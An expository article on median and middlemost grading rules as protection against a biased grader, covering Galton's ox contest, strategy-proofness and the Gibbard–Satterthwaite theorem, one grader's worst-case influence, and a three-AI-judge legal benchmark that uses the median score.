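# Median and Middlemost Grading Rules as a Defence Against a Biased Grader

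## Panels of graders, the median and the biased grader

Skating competitions, wine fairs, music contests and grant committees ask several people to grade the same thing and then combine their grades into one. These people are the graders, together they form a panel, and the combined grade is the final grade. One of the graders may want a particular result for reasons unrelated to the item being graded. Median and middlemost grading rules take the final grade from the middle of the panel's grades, where a single grader who is biased or has an extreme opinion usually has little influence. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into decisions, treats these as voting rules. Statisticians know the median as an estimate that stays reliable when some of the data are bad.

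### Combining five grades

Suppose five graders mark a performance on a scale from 0 to 10, and their grades in order are 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is the sum divided by the number of graders, 32/5 = 6.4. The median is the grade in the middle of the ordered list, 7. The grader who gave the 2 can lower the mean to 6.0 by giving a 0 instead, but the median stays at 7.

The median belongs to a larger class of rules called order functions. If the grades of a panel of $n$ graders, from highest to lowest, are $r_1 \geq r_2 \geq \dots \geq r_n$, the $k$th order function always returns $r_k$, the $k$th highest grade. For the five grades above, the first order function returns 9, the second returns 8 and the fifth returns 2. When $n$ is odd, the median is the order function with $k = (n+1)/2$. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, define the same class by counting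 up from the lowest grade, and call its members quantile rules.

If the grader who gave the 9 goes home, four grades remain, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and no single one of them is in the middle. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, therefore define a middlemost rule. It returns the median for an odd panel and, for an even one, some value between the two middle grades, ends included:

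$$r_{n/2} \;\geq\; \text{final grade} \;\geq\; r_{(n+2)/2}.$$

Here 6, 7 and the halfway point 6.5 all qualify, and the choice among them determines whether a grader can gain by exaggerating.

Order functions require only that the grades be ordered. They therefore work on verbal grades such as "Excellent, Very good, Good, Average, Mediocre", which wine judges near Bordeaux used in a 2006 trial of Balinski and Laraki's method and which cannot be added. A mean makes sense only if each step on the scale is worth the same. Balinski and Laraki doubt that this holds for most invented grades, since an extra point close to perfection often represents much more than an extra point in the middle. Dietrich and List give the example of experts estimating the severity of an earthquake. If the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale is arbitrary, then so is the average of the experts' estimates.

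### Galton, the cranks and the ox

The case for the middle grade owes much to the English statistician Francis Galton, who argued it in *Nature* early in 1907. His first letter, "One Vote, One Value", concerned a jury setting damages and a council setting a sum of money, where every member proposes a different figure. In Karl Pearson's retelling in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, every member ought to have equal authority, but averaging the figures prevents this. Pearson's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes Galton's objection that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". A juror who writes £10,000 when his colleagues write about £100 influences the average far more than any of them.

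Galton's argument for the median was based on majorities. In the earlier example, the five graders gave 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If the final grade is 7, two graders think it too high and two think it too low, so no majority objects to it. If it is 8, the three graders who gave 2, 6 and 7 think it too high. If it is the mean, 6.4, the three who gave 7, 8 and 9 think it too low. For any final grade other than the median, a majority of the graders agree on whether it should be higher or lower.

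Galton told his readers to take the mean of the two middle values when a panel has an even number of graders. Balinski and Laraki say this was an error, and by Galton's own argument it was, because no absolute majority would condemn any value from one middle grade to the other, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the mean.

Galton had already found a way to apply the idea without asking anyone for a figure. In an 1899 paper, which Pearson describes in *Statistical Investigations*, a committee chooses two sums, A and a larger B, and votes by show of hands for less than A, between A and B, or more than B. Galton then estimated the median from the three counts, assuming that opinions follow a normal curve. A member who wants to award a very large sum can only vote for "more than B", and his vote counts the same as any other in that group.

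In *Vox Populi*, published a week after the first letter, Galton (1907) analysed 787 legible cards from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where people paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. He gave the median guess as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb, an error of 9 lb or 0.8 per cent.

Both figures are slightly wrong, though Dietrich and List still repeat them. For *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went through Galton's papers at University College London and found the organiser's letter, which gives the ox's weight as 1,197 lb. The true median, the 394th of the 787 ranked guesses, was 1,208 lb. Galton's draft had the right median and the right error of 11 lb, but a miscopied weight of 1,198 lb, so the subtraction did not work. Galton or someone else then changed the wrong number to fix it. The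 mean of all the guesses was 1,197 lb, the same as the ox's weight.

In Galton's ox-weighing contest at Plymouth, the mean of the guesses was closer to the true weight than the median. Wallis adds that cutting equal numbers of guesses from both ends before averaging would only have moved the estimate towards the median and made it worse. One contest is weak evidence about accuracy, but Pearson notes in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that the median was already known to have a larger probable error than the mean, which had put statisticians off using it. However, nobody at Plymouth had a reason to push the estimate up. Galton stressed that the fee deterred jokers and that the hope of a prize made competitors do their best. The contest is therefore evidence about a crowd of people trying to be right, and it doesn't test how well the median resists a biased grader.

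If one person in that crowd had written 1,000,000 lb on his card, the mean of the 787 guesses would have risen by about 1,270 lb, more than the weight of the ox. The median would have moved by at most one place in the list, and in Galton's table about forty guesses lie between the median and 1,214 lb. A correspondent named Hooker had pointed out in *Nature* that the mean came closer to the published weight. Galton (1907) replied that he had not meant to compare the two in general. But he observed that removing any one value shifts the median by only half a place, while in a short series it may change the mean a great deal, and he proposed that juries and councils openly adopt the median.

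### What a grader wants and what he writes

Galton's crank may be sincere. Other graders know what the item is worth but give it a different grade, and whether a rule works against them depends on what they want.

Some graders want the final grade to match the item's merit. If such a grader gives an 8 and four colleagues he respects settle near 6, he may be content with a 6 because they probably saw something he missed. Others want the final grade to be as close as possible to their own opinion and count any departure from it as a mistake. A partisan grader wants the final grade to be as high or as low as possible, regardless of merit. Balinski and Laraki mention a pairs figure skating judge at the 2002 Olympics who tried to manipulate the outcome for reasons unrelated to the skating.

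Another kind of grader cares only about who wins. He is as happy to see his favourite win by 6 to 5 as by 9 to 2. He can adjust two grades to get that result, his favourite's and the rival's.

Real motives are more varied than this. A grader may want to agree with his colleagues, to stand out from them, or simply to be honest. Balinski and Laraki conclude that judges' aims are unknown in practice and change from one competition to the next, so they look for rules that an organiser can defend without knowing those aims.

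They also insist that a grade is a message, not a preference. A judge may dislike a wine but give it a high grade for its merits. The grade a judge thinks an item deserves, the final grade he wants it to get, and the grade he writes down can all differ. A partisan can think a performance deserves 8, want its final grade to be 0, and write 0.

If a grader wants the final grade to be close to his own opinion, the grade he wants is the one he thinks is deserved, but he may still write a different one. In the panel of 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the grader who wrote 7 believes 7 is right, but the mean is 6.4. If he had written 10, the mean would have been exactly 7. Under averaging, he therefore has a reason to exaggerate by three points, even though he has no corrupt motive.

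### Single-peaked preferences and strategy-proofness

A grader has a single-peaked preference if there is one final grade he likes best, his peak, and, on each side of it, he likes grades less the further they are from it. If his peak is 7, he prefers 8 to 9 and 6 to 5. The definition doesn't specify how he compares grades on opposite sides of the peak, so he may prefer 5 to 8 if he thinks overpraise is worse than underpraise. A partisan grader also has a single-peaked preference, with his peak at one end of the scale.

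A rule is strategy-proof if, whatever grades the others give, no single grader can get a result he prefers by reporting something other than his ideal final grade. He therefore doesn't need to guess the other grades before giving his own. The mean fails this test, as the example of the grader who gains by writing 10 shows, but the median of an odd panel passes it when preferences are single-peaked. The definition covers only a grader acting alone, and groups that coordinate their grades are harder to deal with.

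Galton's rule for even panels, which takes the mean of the two middle grades, also lets a grader gain by exaggerating. With grades of 2, 6, 7 and 8, the result is 6.5. The grader who gave 7, and wants the result to be 7, can give 8 instead. The middle grades are then 6 and 8, and their mean is 7. A panel can prevent this by always taking the lower of the two middle grades, or always the upper, either of which is an order function.

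Under a strategy-proof rule, a grader can do no better than submit the final grade he wants, which for a partisan may be far from the grade he thinks the item deserves. Strategy-proofness therefore does not guarantee honest grading. It removes the incentive to exaggerate for graders whose preferred final grade lies inside the scale, but a partisan who wants a final grade of 0 will still submit 0. Against him, the panel has to rely on how little his 0 can move the result.

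Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give several reasons to object to tactical voting, which some people don't mind. Voters who know less about the other voters cast less effective votes. People waste effort working out tactics. The votes also don't show how much support an option really had, which on a grading panel would mean that the grades no longer record what the graders thought.

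### Why the guarantee needs a condition

An example from Conitzer and Walsh shows why it is difficult to make a rule strategy-proof for every kind of preference. Three voters choose among a, b and c. The option with the most first places wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. The first voter votes for a and the second for b. The third likes c best, then b, then a. If she votes for c, all three options tie and a wins, so she does better to vote for b, which then wins.

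Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that the trouble goes far beyond one badly designed rule, and Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1975. In the version that Conitzer and Walsh give, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns any rule that picks one winner from three or more options without using chance, when voters may have any preferences at all. At least one of these things must be true of such a rule:

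- one fixed voter always gets his favourite;
- some option cannot win however people vote;
- in some situation a voter gains by misreporting what he wants.

Allowing voting rules to use chance adds only a narrow class of strategy-proof rules. Gibbard later proved that any such rule must be a random mixture of rules, each with either at most one person whose vote counts or at most two options that can win.

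Final grades are options too, and a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 has eleven of them. Asking for grades instead of rankings is therefore not enough to avoid the theorem, although Balinski and Laraki blame the ranking model for the impossibility results of their field. Gibbard derived his result from a more general one about "game forms", procedures in which people choose moves and the moves determine an outcome. A dominant strategy is a move that serves a person at least as well as any other, whatever the others do. Only a trivial game form can guarantee everyone such a move for all the preferences they might have. Handing in a grade is a move, so a nontrivial grading rule can guarantee every grader a dominant strategy only if their possible preferences are restricted.

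The median can fail to protect against a grader whose preference has two peaks. Suppose a committee member thinks a project deserves full funding, a 10, or failing that nothing, a 0, because half-measures waste money. His worst result is 5. If his two colleagues have written 2 and 5, the median is 5 if he writes 10 and 2 if he writes 0. He prefers 2, so he does best by reporting the opposite of his ideal.

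The obstacle disappears if preferences like his are excluded. Conitzer and Walsh note that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median is strategy-proof and beats every other option in a majority vote, which is close to what Galton had argued. Balinski and Laraki call single-peakedness a reasonable assumption for most judges who grade. That seems right for one performance on one scale, since someone who thinks it deserves a 7 will rarely prefer a 3 to a 5. The assumption is much less plausible for a grader who cares only who wins, because the grade he wants for one competitor depends on what the rival gets. An organiser can't impose single-peakedness by throwing out the votes that don't fit because, as Conitzer and Walsh point out, that would just force voters to misreport their preferences.

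## How far one grader can move the result

Under the median, how far a partisan grader can pull the result depends on just two of his colleagues' grades.

### The gap in the middle

Suppose a panel has $n = 2k+1$ graders. One of them gives the grade $r$, and the other $2k$ grades, from lowest to highest, are $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_{2k}$. The middle two of these are $x_k$ and $x_{k+1}$. The median of the full panel, including $r$, is the $(k+1)$th lowest grade.

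- If $r$ is below $x_k$, it pushes $x_k$ up one place, into place $k+1$, and the median is $x_k$.
- If $r$ lies between $x_k$ and $x_{k+1}$, it has $k$ grades on either side and is itself the median.
- If $r$ is above $x_{k+1}$, then $x_{k+1}$ keeps its place and is the median.

In one line,

$$\text{final grade} = \min\big(\max(r,\, x_k),\; x_{k+1}\big).$$

The last grader can get any result from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$ but none outside that range, so he can move the result by at most $x_{k+1} - x_k$. Once his grade reaches $x_{k+1}$, raising it further does not change the result.

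Under the mean, by contrast, the final grade is $(S + r)/n$, where $S$ is the sum of the others' grades, $r$ is the biased grader's own grade and $n$ is the number of graders. Each point he adds to his grade raises the result by $1/n$ of a point. On a scale of length $L$, he can move the mean by up to $L/n$, whatever grades his colleagues give.

The formula changes if one grader's vote counts double, as a chairman's might. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) includes such a rule for four people, which takes the median of five entries, two of them from the same person. That person can put the result anywhere between the lowest and highest of the other three reports. If the others report 2, 7 and 9, he can get any result from 2 to 9.

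A panel with an even number of graders needs a rule for handling the two middle grades. With $n = 2k$, the other graders number $2k - 1$, so they have a single middle grade, $x_k$. If the panel always takes the lower middle grade, the last grader can set the result anywhere from $x_{k-1}$ to $x_k$. If it takes the upper, he can set it anywhere from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$. If the panel averages the two middle grades, he can move the result by up to half the distance from $x_{k-1}$ to $x_{k+1}$. With only two graders, that average is the mean, and each of them can move it by up to half the scale.

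### A panel that agrees and a panel that is split

Here are two panels of five graders, each using a scale from 0 to 10. In both, the fifth grader gives a 10 instead of his honest grade.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| The other four grades | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 8, 9 |
| The fifth grader's honest grade | 7 | 5 |
| Median when he writes 10 instead | stays at 7 | rises from 5 to 8 |
| Mean when he writes 10 instead | rises from 7.0 to 7.6 | rises from 5.4 to 6.4 |
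| Medians within his reach | 7 only | 3 to 8 |
| Means within his reach | 5.6 to 7.6 | 4.4 to 6.4 |

In Panel A, the two middle grades from the other four graders are both 7, so the fifth grader cannot change the median. In Panel B, they are 3 and 8, so he can move the median across a range of five points, but the mean across only two.

The median therefore protects a panel that roughly agrees, but leaves a split panel vulnerable to a biased grader. Two members of Panel B think the work is poor and two think it is good, so the fifth has something close to a casting vote. If he is honest, a 5 may be a sensible result, but if he is partisan, the panel gets an 8 that two of its members think far too high. He need not give a conspicuous grade to do this, since an 8 has the same effect as a 10.

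A grader has less power under the median than under the mean when the gap between the others' two middle grades is smaller than $L/n$. For five graders on a ten-point scale, that means a gap of less than two points. This comparison depends on the scale having ends. Galton's jurors could name any sum of money, so one juror's power over the mean was unlimited, while his power over the median was still the gap between two of his colleagues' figures.

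In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki measure resistance to manipulation by counting the graders who can raise the result and those who can lower it. The median does much better than the mean by this measure, because every grader who isn't already at an end of the scale can move the mean in either direction. But the count gives the same weight to a grader who can shift the result by a tenth of a point and one who can shift it by five points, so it doesn't show what goes wrong in Panel B.

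### What an organiser can promise in advance

An organiser who uses the mean of $n$ grades on a scale of length $L$ can tell competitors before the event that no grader can move a final grade by more than $L/n$. With the median, the smallest limit the organiser can promise is $L$, the full length of the scale.

Researchers in differential privacy have worked out how far one value can move a statistic. They want to publish statistics without revealing any one person's data, usually by adding random noise, and the noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of changing one record. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, give the worst case for the median. If just over half the values are at the bottom of the scale and the rest are at the top, changing one value can move the median from one end to the other. This can happen with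 only three values. In an example from *Differentially Private Naive Bayes Classifier using Smooth Sensitivity* (2020), the values are 0, 0 and 1, and changing one of the zeros to a 1 moves the median from 0 to 1.

Nissim and colleagues add that the median is not very sensitive on typical data. Once all the grades are in, changing one can move the median no further than the next grade up or down. The worst case can be very different from the typical case. In a simulation for *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy*, Hu, Drechsler and Kim (2021) generated 10,001 values between 0 and 1, most of them near the low end. When they added enough noise to cover the worst case for the median, at their strictest privacy setting, the published medians ran from about −50 to 100, while the means remained usable. When they instead scaled the noise to a smoothed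 measure of the median's sensitivity on their actual data and similar datasets, almost all the published medians fell within the range of the data. For the distribution they used, neighbouring values near the median are typically about 0.000026 apart, whereas one record can move the mean by up to 0.0001.

The smoothing was necessary because the gap can change abruptly. Suppose five graders give 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8. None of them can move the median alone. If one of the 3s had been an 8, the grades would be 3, 3, 3, 8 and 8, and any of the three low graders could raise the median to 8. An organiser who checks the gap after the event should therefore also look a place or two further along the list.

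### Larger panels

Adding graders usually narrows the gap. Let $f(m)$ be the density of grades at the median, meaning the share of graders per point of the scale. A panel of $n$ then has about $n f(m)$ grades per point near the middle, and the typical distance between neighbours is

$$\text{gap} \approx \frac{1}{n\, f(m)}.$$

Both this gap and the mean's $L/n$ shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the comparison between the two rules depends on the density. The median gives a single grader less power, on average, when $f(m)$ exceeds $1/L$, that is, when grades are more crowded near the middle than if they were spread evenly over the scale. If each grade is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, a single grader has exactly the same power on average under both rules, because the $2k$ other grades cut the scale into $n$ pieces, each $L/n$ long on average, and the middle gap is one of those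 pieces.

Real panels usually agree better than that. Suppose grades on a ten-point scale follow a bell curve around 7 with a standard deviation of one point. The most one grader can move the median is then, on average, about 0.6 of a point in a panel of five, 0.3 in a panel of nine and 0.025 in a panel of 101. In the same panels, one grader can move the mean by up to 2, 1.1 and 0.1 points.

These are averages, and the gaps on a particular panel may be larger. *Spacings Around An Order Statistic* (2017) proves that in large samples from a continuous distribution, the gaps next to a middle value, suitably rescaled, behave like independent exponential random variables. A gap therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of being more than three times its average size.

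The formula breaks down when the graders fall into two camps, because the density in the middle is zero. If half the others write 3 and half write 8, the last grader can move the median by up to five points, whether there are four others or four hundred. A larger panel makes such a tie less likely. If each grader is equally likely to write 3 or 8, the others split evenly 38 per cent of the time in a panel of five, 27 per cent in a panel of nine and 8 per cent in a panel of 101. The last grader's average power in the panel of 101 is then 0.4 of a point, four times his power under the mean. The chance of a tie falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, more slowly than his power under the mean, which falls as $1/n$.

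A lopsided division is much safer, since both middle grades then usually belong to the larger camp. If each grader has a 60 per cent chance of writing 8, the other hundred graders split evenly only about 1 per cent of the time. The risk is greatest when the panel is divided close to half and half, and adding more graders from the same two camps reduces it only slowly.

### Coarse scales

So far the grades could take any value. On real scales, graders often give the same grade, so the gap is often exactly zero.

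In the men's short programme at the 2001 Four Continents figure skating championships, nine judges marked each skater from 0 to 12 in steps of 0.1. Balinski and Laraki reprint the marks for the six leaders. The championship did not use medians, but the marks show what one judge could have done if it had.

| Skater | Median | Most one judge could raise it | Most one judge could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
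| Eldredge | 11.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Li | 10.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Savoie | 10.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda | 10.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weiss | 10.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tamura | 10.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If one of the judges who gave Tamura 10.8 had given him 0 instead, his mean would have fallen from 10.64 to 9.44 and his median from 10.7 to 10.6.

Few judges would dare to do that, and a discreet exaggeration moves the mean much less. In Balinski and Laraki's example, a judge raises her mark for Li from 11.2 to 11.9, which lifts his mean from 10.93 to 11.01, a change about the size of the steps in the table. This would not have affected Li's median, because her mark was already above it. The median's advantage over the mean is largest against a grader who is willing to exaggerate openly.

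With fewer grades to choose from, ties are more common and each step is larger, so one grader can move the median less often but further. His average influence changes little. Suppose the other graders' two middle grades would be 0.3 of a point apart on a fine scale. If the panel must use whole numbers, those two grades usually round to the same number, and the last grader cannot move the median. About three times in ten they round to different numbers, and he can move it by a full point, which on a verbal scale might be the difference between "Good" and "Very good". With only two grades, the median becomes a majority vote, in which one voter decides the result if the others tie and has no influence otherwise.

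When there are many voters and few grades, so many voters give the median grade that a single voter can almost never change it. Balinski and Laraki report a 2011 French poll in which 991 registered voters graded possible presidential candidates. Martine Aubry's median was "Good", with 38.0 per cent of voters grading her higher and 49.3 per cent lower. Even then, about seven more voters would have had to grade her below "Good" to lower her median by a grade.

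### Three AI judges

A panel of three is the smallest with a true middle score, and each grader can move the median only between the other two graders' scores. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used such a panel to test how well 26 language models conduct a legal consultation. Each model interviewed a simulated client and wrote a memo. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the work against checklists written by legal experts. The last two judges were also among the 26 models tested. Each judge's decisions were converted to scores between 0 and 1, and the final score was the median. A judge did not score models from its own company, and when that left only two judges, the final score was their mean.

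Zhang and colleagues chose the median so that if one judge was unusually strict or lenient, the other two would settle the score. They then calculated what would have happened had they used the mean for the full panels. They report 168,383 comparisons, although the counts in their table add up to 195,451, or 142,413 without the two composite scores, Elicitation and Resolution.

| Score | Differences above 0.05 | Average difference | Largest difference | 95th percentile | Observations |
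|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue Resolution | 51.3% | 0.066 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 31,640 |
| Inquiry | 50.3% | 0.061 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 31,640 |
| Elicitation | 31.1% | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.111 | 26,519 |
| Fidelity | 28.7% | 0.037 | 0.307 | 0.091 | 26,095 |
| Fact Coverage | 27.3% | 0.037 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 26,519 |
| Resolution | 27.3% | 0.038 | 0.264 | 0.111 | 26,519 |
| Fact Resolution | 25.9% | 0.035 | 0.333 | 0.100 | 26,519 |

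The choice of rule matters most for Inquiry, which records whether the model asked the right questions, and Issue Resolution, which records whether the memo dealt with the right legal points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the professional judgement these two scores require. Checklist length probably accounts for some of it too, since a case has about twelve facts to check but only about seven items on the checklist for each of these scores. If one judge disagrees with the other two about a single item out of six, the mean and the median differ by 0.056, which is enough to count as a difference above 0.05. The same disagreement about one fact out of twelve makes a difference of only 0.028.

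The table doesn't directly measure how far one judge could have moved a score. For three grades $a \le b \le c$,

$$\text{mean} - \text{median} = \frac{(c-b)-(b-a)}{3},$$

so the two rules agree whenever the grades are evenly spaced, even at 0, 0.5 and 1, where either outer judge could shift the median by half the scale. But the formula does give a minimum. The larger of the two gaps must be at least three times the difference between the mean and the median. For Issue Resolution, the top 5 per cent of differences are 0.222 or more, so in at least one case in twenty a single judge could have moved the median by two thirds of the scale. No judge could ever have moved the mean of three by more than one third.

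If three judges give grades of 0, 0 and 1, the median is 0. The judge who gave the 1 cannot change it, but either of the other two could raise it to 1 by changing their own grade. The median therefore works well here if the biased judge gave the 1, and badly if he gave one of the 0s.

None of this shows which rule gives better scores. Legal experts agreed with the panel on 95.5 per cent of 422 checklist items, but Zhang and colleagues did not report how the experts' scores compared with the mean, and they did not add a deliberately biased judge to the panel.

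The recusal rule removes the judge with the most obvious reason to be partial, but it lets each of the two remaining judges move the score by up to half the scale, however closely they would have agreed with a third. This affects eight of the 26 models, including the top five on the leaderboard. A reserve judge from a fourth company would have kept those panels at three.

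## Why reporting the grade you want is the best strategy under a median

A grader usually submits his grade without seeing the others, so he can't know how wide the gap in the middle will be. Under the median of an odd panel, a grader with a single-peaked preference doesn't need to know this. The proof has only three cases.

### The proof

Let $p$ be the final grade the grader would like best, and let $m$ be the median when he reports $p$. The other grades stay fixed.

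- If $p < m$, he finds the result too high. His grade is already below the median, so any other grade up to $m$ leaves the median where it is. A grade above $m$ either changes nothing or raises the median, which takes it further from $p$.
- If $p > m$, he finds the result too low. Any grade from $m$ upwards leaves the median at $m$, and a lower grade either changes nothing or pulls the median down.
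- If $p = m$, he already has exactly what he wants.

*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) uses the same three cases to show that reviewers of scientific papers can't gain by misreporting their recommendations when the median is used to combine them.

The proof shows that writing $p$ is never worse than writing another grade. Often it is no better either, because a grader whose colleagues closely agree may be unable to move the median. But any other grade can leave him with a worse result. Suppose he wants a 7 and writes 9. If his colleagues' two middle grades are 6 and 9, the median is 9, when writing 7 would have made it 7. Game theorists therefore call writing $p$ a weakly dominant strategy.

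### What the mean rewards

Under the mean, a grader's best report depends on what everyone else writes. If the other $n-1$ graders average $\bar{x}$, the report that brings the mean to exactly $p$ is

$$r = p + (n-1)(p - \bar{x}).$$

When grades are averaged, a grader on a panel of five who wants a final grade of 7 has to write 9 if his colleagues average 6.5. If they average 6, he would need to write 11, so he writes 10, the highest grade allowed. In a larger panel each grade counts for less, so he has to exaggerate more. With 21 graders, he has to write three points above the grade he wants even if his colleagues average only 0.15 below it.

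His colleagues can make the same calculation. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015) describe the result as a "tug-of-war", in which people exaggerate and counter-exaggerate because they know the decision-maker will average their reports. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2018), in *Beyond Outcomes*, work out the equilibrium for three people who each choose a number from 0 to 100. Suppose their ideals are 20, 40 and 90. Truthful reports would average 50. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing his report alone, the person with the lowest ideal reports 0 and the person with the highest reports 100. The one in the middle reports 20, which makes the mean 40, his ideal.

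The mean of these strategic reports equals the median of the three ideals whenever the middle ideal lies between 33⅓ and 66⅔. If the middle ideal is lower, the middle grader also writes 0, and the mean is 33⅓. So a panel of sophisticated graders may get something close to a median even if the organiser averages their grades. But the middle grader has to predict the others' reports. If he simply reports his ideal of 40, the mean is 46.7. The organiser also receives grades of 0, 20 and 100, from which she can't recover what anyone thought.

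### A partisan's truthful 10

Balinski and Laraki write that under a strategy-proof rule a judge's dominant strategy is to assign "the grade he believes is the correct one", provided he likes the final grade less the further it is from that one. A partisan doesn't meet this condition. Suppose his four colleagues have written 5, 6, 7 and 8, and he thinks the work deserves a 4 but wants it to get a 10. The median would be 6 if he wrote 4, but it is 7 if he writes 10. The three-case proof applies to him with $p = 10$, so 10 is his best report and, in the sense of the proof, a truthful one.

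Dietrich and List's definition of manipulation doesn't cover the partisan. They say a grader manipulates if he misrepresents his judgement and thereby moves the result towards his sincere judgement. The partisan's sincere grade is 4, and he has moved the result away from it, from 6 to 7. A rule can therefore be non-manipulable in their sense while partisans go on writing 10s, and an organiser can't tell from the grades whether a 10 came from a partisan or an enthusiast.

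Strategy-proofness does help with the rest of the panel. Under the mean, a grader who suspects that a biased colleague will give a 10 has a reason to mark the work down to compensate. He has no such reason under the median, where he still does best by reporting the grade he wants.

### Preferences about more than one grade

The proof requires that the grader's preference be single-peaked and concern only this item's final grade. The committee member who wanted full funding or nothing fails the first condition. A grader who meets it can still have a reason to misreport if he cares how two items' grades compare.

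Suppose three examiners mark two essays. One of them thinks both deserve a 7, but he cares most that they get the same mark. His colleagues give the first essay 5 and 5, and the second 5 and 8. The first essay gets a 5 whatever he writes. Writing 7 for the second would give it a 7, so he does better to write 5, which gives both essays the same mark. His ideal grade for the second essay depends on the grade the first one gets. The same is true of a grader who cares only about who wins, and a bribe can change a grader's ideal too.

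Graders may care about the grade they write as well as the final grade. Suppose a skating federation stops inviting judges whose marks stray far from the panel's. A judge who thinks a performance deserves a 4, but expects his colleagues to write 7, won't expect a 4 to change the median, and writing it could lose him his next invitation. If three of five judges think the performance deserves a 4 and each expects the others to write 7, all three write 7 and the median is 7, although most of the panel disagrees with it. Because a truthful grade often makes no difference to the result, even a weak competing motive can outweigh the reason to give one.

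### Graders with different evidence

The argument so far assumes that each grader knows which grade he wants. But a careful grader might change his mind if he knew what his colleagues had noticed, so he can't be sure which grade he wants when he writes one down.

Suppose one grader on a panel of three has evidence that points to an 8, and he wants the final grade to be halfway between 8 and the average of the grades his two colleagues' evidence suggests. Suppose also that the colleagues report exactly those grades. If they report 3 and 9, which average 6, he wants a 7 and should report 7. If they report 7 and 10, which average 8.5, he wants an 8.25 and should report 8.25. No single report is best in both cases, so he has no dominant strategy.

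Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2022), in *Voting with Interdependent Values*, study voters of this kind. Voter $i$ has a private signal $s_i$, and his ideal is

$$y_i = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\,\bar{s}_{-i},$$

where $\bar{s}_{-i}$ is the average of the other voters' signals. If $\gamma = 1$, he would learn nothing useful from them. If $\gamma = 1/n$, everyone would agree once they had pooled their evidence.

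An organiser might try to pool the graders' evidence for them. She asks each grader for his evidence, calculates what each would want if he knew all of it, and takes the median of these informed ideals. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$ and evidence of 2, 6 and 8, the informed ideals are 4.5, 5.5 and 6, so the result is 5.5. The third grader would prefer 6. If he claims that his evidence points to a 10, the organiser calculates ideals of 5, 6 and 7, and the result is 6. His exaggeration works because it raises the organiser's estimate of what the middle grader would want.

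Gershkov and colleagues prove that every rule that always picks the informed median gives some voter a reason to misreport if evidence comes in many degrees, there are at least three possible results and $\gamma$ lies strictly between $1/n$ and 1. In their model, the problem disappears when evidence can only be favourable or unfavourable, because nobody can then overstate its strength. They also show that a median can achieve the more modest goal of picking the result that would beat every other in a majority vote among people who each know only their own evidence.

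Whether the mean or the median does better depends partly on how much the graders would agree if they shared their evidence. If they would agree completely, the mean is ideal. For example, evidence of 2, 6 and 7 averages 5, and with $\gamma = 1/3$ all three graders would want a grade of 5, so none of them has a reason to exaggerate. The median would give 6, which none of them wants. If they would learn nothing from one another, they have a reason to exaggerate under the mean but not under the median. *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations* (Grüner and Kiel, 2004) compares the two rules for different degrees of interdependence and includes the council of the European Central Bank among its applications.

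*Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) shows that the mean can outperform the median even when the graders' interests conflict, if the organiser chooses well which reports to allow. When the graders' information is uniformly distributed, the mean gives them more total satisfaction than the median if each rule uses its own best set of permitted reports. This holds for any number of graders and any degree of interdependence, and with many graders it extends to a wider class of distributions. Restricting reports can help, for example, by limiting exaggeration, since nobody can write 10 if the highest permitted grade is 8.

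This is a reason to use averaging on an expert panel whose members mostly want to get the answer right. It is a weaker reason where the organiser fears a partisan, who will not change his mind whatever the evidence. The organiser would also need to know a lot about her graders to choose the right restriction.

### Even panels

On a panel of $n = 2k$, the other graders have a single middle grade, $x_k$. If the organiser averages the two middle grades of the full panel, a grader who wants the result to be $p$ should write

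$$r = p + (p - x_k),$$

as long as this lies between the grades on either side of $x_k$. In other words, he doubles his distance from his colleagues' middle grade, which is why the grader who wanted a 7 from colleagues at 2, 6 and 8 wrote 8. Noothigattu and colleagues use the smallest possible case. Two reviewers recommend 1 and 0, the result is 0.5, and the first reviewer can get her 1 by reporting a 2.

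The incentive to exaggerate is much weaker under the median than under the mean, where a grader gets the result he wants by reporting a grade $n$ times as far from his colleagues' average as that result is. Under the median, he gains nothing by going beyond the next colleague's grade. The incentive hardly matters on a panel of forty, but it may on a panel of four.

Dietrich and List mention choosing between the two middle grades at random. This keeps the rule strategy-proof, because either way the result is the grade at a fixed place in the order. With grades of 2, 6, 7 and 8, the grader who wants a 7 and writes 7 has an even chance of a 6 or a 7. If he writes 8, the even chance is of a 6 or an 8, which is worse for him. Competitors may dislike having their grades decided at random, but an organiser can avoid this by always taking the lower middle grade or always the upper.

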